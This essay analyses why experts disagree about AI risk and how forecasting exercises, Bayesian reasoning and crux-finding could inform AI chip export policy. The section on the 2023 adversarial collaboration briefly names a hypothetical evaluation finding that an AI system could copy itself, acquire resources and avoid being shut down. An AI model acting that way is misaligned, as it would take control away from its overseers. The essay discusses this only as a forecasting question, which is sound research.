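The second piece moves the first analyst across the threshold, so both now recommend withholding AI, although they are still 61 points apart. A government only needs its advisers to be on the same side of the threshold, which is a much weaker condition than agreement. Similarly, CoCom's members could agree on a list of goods without agreeing on the reasons for it.

The table treats each piece of evidence as independent of the others, but much of the evidence about AI is not. Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads and METR's assessment of the company both draw on Anthropic's internal records, so an analyst who considers them separate findings may count some evidence twice.

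The analysts must also agree that the evidence is three times as likely under one view as under the other. If the first analyst thinks the result was equally likely under the general-purpose view, the factor is one, and the estimate stays at 5% no matter how many such results arrive. This position is realistic, since Narayanan and Kapoor have always accepted that AI methods can improve very quickly, and an impressive new model therefore hardly surprises them. The second analyst, who has meanwhile reached 93%, may think the first is stubborn, but both are following the same rule.

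#### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem that seems to rule out disagreements like this one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises the theorem as showing that rational people who follow Bayes' rule must have identical current probabilities if they have identical priors and common knowledge of each other's current probabilities and rationality. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

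Analysts don't have to show each other their evidence, because their probabilities already carry information about it. If an analyst's colleague started with the same prior and has reached 60%, she must have seen something he hasn't. He should move towards her estimate, and she can learn from how far he moves.

Identical priors are the condition that most obviously fails in the export debate. If the colleague started at 60%, the analyst can't learn anything about the evidence from her estimate. Common knowledge fails too, because companies and officials have reasons to misstate what they think, and anything that stops people from sharing data tends to stop them from sharing honest estimates. Motivated reasoning is also common, so the rationality condition often fails.

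For example, if Aumann's conditions held, the published conclusions of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic would be enough to produce agreement. In practice, someone who suspects that METR's staff expected rapid progress all along will want to see the evidence behind the conclusions.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design or carry out a study together to locate or test their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on it in 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

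Participants in the project estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Someone could think such a catastrophe very unlikely and still expect AI to give one state a decisive advantage over the others, so the estimates are little help in deciding whether to sell chips. The project is more useful for testing whether well-informed opponents can find their cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their conclusions.

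Eleven of the 22 participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. The worried participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

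The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. The sceptics had little to do with even the small drop among the worried participants. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention politicians and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. The groups also largely agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed far more about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected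 this in 2450.

#### The best shared question

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they had mostly been waiting for a real demonstration. If years passed without one, the worried group would become somewhat less worried.

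Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, the answer to even this question would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

The two groups' best questions had less in common. The worried participants mostly wanted to know about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' best questions concerned lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, which people argue about constantly, were of little use to either group. Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030.

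This project was small, its participants were chosen for their strong disagreement, and it took place before most of the AI progress that now dominates the debate. Less divided groups might have changed their views more. But if intelligent people hardly change their minds after spending dozens of hours on a question and understanding each other's arguments, officials should not expect a few hearings or workshops to settle the export debate.

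Some sceptics still thought the disagreement mattered less for policy than it seemed to. One wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. This is the same situation as the two analysts at 32% and 93%. Measuring only the gap between estimates would not have shown this.

### What makes a question useful

Rosenberg and colleagues measure a question's quality in two ways. Its value of information is how much the answer would change one person's belief on average. Its value of discrimination is how much the answer would change the difference between two people's beliefs. They call a question a convergent crux if the two people should expect to disagree less after learning the answer, and a divergent crux if they should expect to disagree more.

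It is surprisingly hard for a question to be a convergent crux. Suppose analysts A and B give the superweapon view probabilities of a and b. They consider a yes-or-no question, and both give "yes" a probability of q. After a "yes" their probabilities for the superweapon view would be a₁ and b₁, and after a "no" they would be a₀ and b₀.

A person's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use this identity to measure how informative questions are. For the two analysts it gives

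a = qa₁ + (1 − q)a₀ and b = qb₁ + (1 − q)b₀.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

a − b = q(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − q)(a₀ − b₀).

The gap today, on the left side, equals the gap they should expect after the answer, on the right. This gap is signed, so it becomes negative if B overtakes A. If the analysts care only about the size of the gap, they should expect it to stay the same or grow.

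For example, suppose that one analyst starts at 60% and the other at 5%, and both think "yes" has a 50% chance. A "yes" would move them to 80% and 8%, and a "no" to 40% and 2%. The gap between them would be either 72 or 38 points, an average of 55, which is the same as before. The answer would be informative, especially for the analyst at 60%, but they could not expect it to bring them closer.

Opponents can expect a question to bring their views closer only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. Suppose they ask whether, by the end of 2027, AI will do at least 10% of the research at some leading laboratory without supervision. The analyst who starts at 60% expects a rapid takeoff and gives "yes" an 80% chance, while the analyst who starts at 5% expects supervision to remain a bottleneck and gives "yes" a 20% chance.

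| | Analyst at 60% | Analyst at 5% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "yes" | 70% | 17% | 53 |
| After "no" | 20% | 2% | 18 |

These figures satisfy the rule for both analysts, since 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 and 0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 2 = 5. The gap between their estimates shrinks either way, because one of them will be surprised. A "no" would also end their disagreement over policy by putting both below the government's 25% threshold, while a "yes" would leave them on opposite sides of it.

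Specialists and superforecasters in an earlier tournament had often agreed about AI's near future while disagreeing about extinction. People who expect the same things by 2030 cannot expect events before then to settle their disagreement, which helps to explain why the 2023 participants found so little that would change their minds. Participants in the export debate may find more, because the AI Futures Project and the people who expect persistent bottlenecks make clearly different predictions for 2027. At least some of their disagreement should therefore be testable soon.

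### What happened in the earlier tournament

The 2023 project followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants, whom *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute) describes as either specialists in subjects relevant to human survival or superforecasters. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views.

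They think this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people with limited time and attention looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when nobody could check their forecasts for decades. Two findings support this explanation. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long term.

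The evidence fits that explanation without proving it. Even an unbiased person who expects AI to become dangerous around 2045 should make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. The forecasters' mistakes about other people's opinions are harder to explain this way, though they may have spent most of their time with people who agreed with them.

#### Scoring the forecasts

By September 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests, which both groups had underestimated. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

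| What AI achieved | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

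The ratios show how much each result should shift an observer's trust from the superforecasters to the specialists on questions like these. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and an observer who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the specialists almost completely. But all four results probably have the same explanation, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. In that case the right factor is closer to three, which would raise the observer's trust in the specialists from 50% to about 75%. Two people who disagree about whether the results are independent could therefore read the same scores and form very different opinions of the superforecasters.

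Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. Participants' accuracy had almost no relation to how dangerous they thought AI was, so these track records do little to settle the long-term dispute. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030 and might show a clearer difference in accuracy between the two groups.

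The most important forecasts about export policy are easier to check because they cover shorter periods. A claim that China will lack chips in 2028, for example, can be checked that year. If Karger and colleagues are right that people reason more carelessly when nobody can check them, forecasts with dates and figures should improve the export debate even before the results are known.

### RAND's three cruxes

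Sarma and colleagues divide the dispute about AI timelines into three cruxes in their RAND report. They also suggest what would resolve each one.

| Crux | What people disagree about | What would help to resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether larger versions of current models can reach AGI, or whether it needs new methods | How well models that cost $10 billion or more to train handle problems unlike anything in their training data |
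| Diffusion | How quickly AGI would change the economy and society | Perhaps only seeing how far more capable systems cope with regulation, old equipment and reluctant organisations |
| Takeoff | How quickly AI would improve after reaching human level, and whether outsiders would notice in time | The share of AI research that AI does, especially from companies' internal records |

Higher test scores alone won't settle much of the disagreement about capability, because both sides expect scores to keep rising. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar visual puzzles, among the tasks on which models were still well below experts. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on it, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. People who believe in current methods can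 count this as strong evidence, but doubters can answer that developers may have become very good at this kind of puzzle, as Sarma and colleagues had already suggested of earlier scores.

Diffusion may be the hardest crux to resolve gradually. If AI is widely used but has not yet raised national productivity, one person can conclude that it diffuses slowly, while another can point out that electricity followed the same pattern before it transformed industry. Evidence on takeoff, by contrast, is already accumulating, but automating more research does not prove that research is accelerating, because companies may need more automation just to keep up the old pace as discoveries become harder.

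An official who had answers to all three questions would know a lot about p, the probability of a decisive advantage, but much less about how well withholding AI works or what its downsides are.

#### The warning about trip wires

Sarma and colleagues advise against turning these indicators into trip wires, levels that automatically cause a government to act. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests whose designers expected them to remain difficult for years, and no single milestone caused a dramatic change in policy. The right level is hard to choose in advance, people argue about what it means once AI reaches it, and the best response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

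This argument is partly persuasive, because a government that had promised in 2020 to act when AI passed a bar exam would have acted on a poor measure of danger. But past milestones may have failed to change policy because nobody had promised to respond to them, rather than because of a flaw in the milestones. Officials who always wait to judge the full context can also postpone a decision indefinitely.

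The report does support weaker triggers, which would make officials review their assumptions without committing them to a particular response. For example, a government could promise to publish a new estimate of p and a decision on chip sales within 60 days of an agreed event. It could still change nothing, but it would have to explain why, and its critics could compare the explanation with what it had written beforehand.

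### Searching for cruxes with language models

Opponents are not always willing to spend eight weeks together, so some researchers have looked for cruxes in what people have already said. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The researchers used several language models to extract guests' arguments about AI and split them into premises: claims about current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions, and value judgements. The models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and marked where the two could not both be right.

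For existential risk, they traced 40% of the basic disagreements to claims about causes and 26% to forecasts. Claims about current facts made up nearly 39% of the premises in the arguments but accounted for 19% of the basic disagreements. Only 11% were about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

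One of LeCun's premises is that AI breakthroughs will spread so quickly through the technology industry that nobody will gain a lasting decisive advantage. In the export debate, opponents of early restriction believe something similar about states. Koçak and colleagues think that research and well-designed tests can narrow disagreements about causal claims like this one, and that forecasts can change as evidence arrives. Disputes about values or definitions need negotiation or clearer language instead.

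That is encouraging, but values may matter more in the export debate than they did on the podcast. Nearly everybody opposes extinction, but a Dutch minister and an American senator can reasonably disagree about how many lost sales are worth a small gain in security. People also leave their values unstated more often than their facts. Koçak and colleagues had the models infer unstated premises, but those inferences can be wrong, and the reasons guests give on a podcast may not be why they hold their views.

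#### Predicting cruxes in advance

A person may not know which questions their own opinion depends on, and nobody can rerun their thinking to find out. Researchers can, however, rerun a language model. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (October 2026), Reber, Reber and colleagues had models forecast the same event several times and recorded the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. They also asked models to predict those questions beforehand.

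The main test covered 59 college basketball games. For one game, a model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts actually differed over matters such as how often one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game. The researchers grouped predicted and actual cruxes that had the same meaning. On average, only 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds, compared with the 39.2% expected if the labels "predicted" and "actual" were shuffled at random. The models therefore did worse than chance at anticipating their own disagreements. Results were similar for 15 real-world events, such as a possible airline bankruptcy.

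The finding has several limits. The models that made the predictions in the basketball test were fairly small, and in the test on real-world events they had not seen the search results that the forecasts used. The method counts every crux equally, so a model that missed ten trivial cruxes but found the important one would score badly. A single program determined which cruxes matched. A model's repeated forecasts may also be a poor guide to how people disagree.

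*CruxBench* tested something more practical: whether AI models can suggest questions whose answers change people's forecasts. Dai and colleagues gave eight models 293 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and asked them to suggest a smaller question about each one that would be answered sooner. They then measured how much the market price moved when that answer became known. The best models did only slightly better than choosing a moment at random. Stronger models did better than weaker ones, so models released since the test may be more useful.

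Neither paper studied people arguing about exports, but both suggest caution when a commentator confidently announces what would change their mind. They also suggest an inexpensive experiment in which researchers could collect several dozen analyses of the same chip sale, compare them in pairs, and list the factual claims on which they differ. That list might be quite different from the one the analysts would give if asked what would change their minds.

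### Different cruxes or different standards of evidence

The failure to find good shared questions could mean that each side would respond to different evidence. It could also mean that the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence, so that no result could change both their minds.

The 2023 collaboration provides the best support for the view that different questions would change each side's mind. Both groups could name events that would change their estimates, though a few events would have changed both groups' estimates. If this interpretation is right, the two sides in the export debate should agree on a list with several questions for each side instead of looking for one decisive question. A supporter of controls might care most about whether Chinese laboratories fall behind, and an opponent about whether an AI advantage has ever won a battle. Each side would have to accept in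 advance that the other's questions are legitimate.

There is also a strong case that the two groups judge arguments by different standards. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future. Many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. New data about AI will not show which comparison is better. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that the whole field may resemble a young science whose members have not yet agreed on which questions to ask or how to interpret what they observe.

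*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found something similar in a survey of 111 AI experts. Their opinions fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People who thought they could always switch off a badly behaved AI also tended to think that it would have no goals of its own and that others exaggerated the danger. If beliefs support each other like this, evidence against one may not change the others much. But only about 10% of the experts Field contacted replied. The least worried were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, so some of the disagreement might disappear if they learned more. However, the 2023 participants knew each other's arguments well and still disagreed.

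Analysts disagree even about whether to use a single probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates the problem with a six-sided die. An observer knows that one side has a star and that three more might have one. They might put their confidence in rolling a star at 1/6, counting only the side they are sure of, and the plausibility of a star at 4/6, counting all the sides that might have one. If an official's knowledge about decisive AI were like this, p would lie somewhere between 17% and 67%, with the 25% threshold inside the range. Two officials who knew the same things could then disagree only because they put the burden of proof in different places. One who demands proof before restricting trade would use the lower figure and sell, while one who demands proof before taking a risk would use the higher figure and refuse.

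In the export debate, the difference in standards of evidence is probably real but smaller than it looks. The sceptics of 2023 said that a demonstration of dangerous abilities would persuade them. Their standard causes trouble mainly because controls that take effect slowly may have to start before any demonstration. An early restrictor and a sceptic could therefore agree about what would prove the danger and still disagree about whether to wait for it. They would then be disagreeing about how much warning to expect, which depends partly on takeoff speed, so evidence could help resolve the dispute.

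Experience in other fields also suggests that opponents can learn something without changing sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of this last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. A similar result would be valuable for export policy. Two analysts might never agree about AI in general and still agree that a short lead matters in hacking but not much in shipbuilding.

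### Questions for an exercise on export controls

An exercise on export controls could begin by asking participants for their thresholds as well as their probabilities, which together show how much evidence each person would need to change their advice. If both analysts have a threshold of 25%, the one at 5% needs evidence about 6.3 times as likely if the superweapon view is true as if it is false. The one at 60% needs evidence 4.5 times as likely if the view is false as if it is true. Each could then try to name an event that would provide evidence that strong. An analyst who can't name one doesn't foresee any evidence that would change their advice.

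Before anyone knows the answer to a question, the participants should also write down how strongly each possible answer would count as evidence. The first analyst could still decide later that a result was unsurprising, but colleagues could ask why the analyst had written a year earlier that it would be so surprising.

The best questions would be those on which the two sides expect different answers. The table lists some candidates, with each side's predictions inferred from the arguments it already makes.

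| Question | Supporters of early restriction | Opponents | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the best Chinese models be more than a year behind the best American ones at the end of 2028? | More likely | Less likely | Whether withholding chips works |
| Will Huawei's sales of AI chips outside China reach a tenth of Nvidia's by the end of 2028? | Less likely | More likely | What the controls cost |
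| Will AI do at least 10% of a leading laboratory's research without supervision by the end of 2027? | More likely | Less likely | The chance of a decisive advantage |

Both sides could fit the answers to the first two questions to their own views, a problem the third question largely avoids. If Chinese models were far behind in 2028, supporters would credit the controls, and opponents might say that China would have fallen behind anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the other policy. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking for conditional forecasts. Each person would give one estimate that assumes the controls continue and another that assumes Washington lifts them. Only one estimate could be scored, but the difference between the two would show how much that person thinks the controls achieve.

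Researchers would also have to choose participants carefully. In 2023, both groups expected to be influenced by what their own peers came to believe. That might reflect deference, or a reasonable belief that trusted colleagues would only change their minds for good reasons. In either case, an exercise would probably have more effect if it included people whom intelligence officers, Dutch trade officials and Nvidia's engineers already trust, because they would treat it as evidence if someone they trusted changed their mind.
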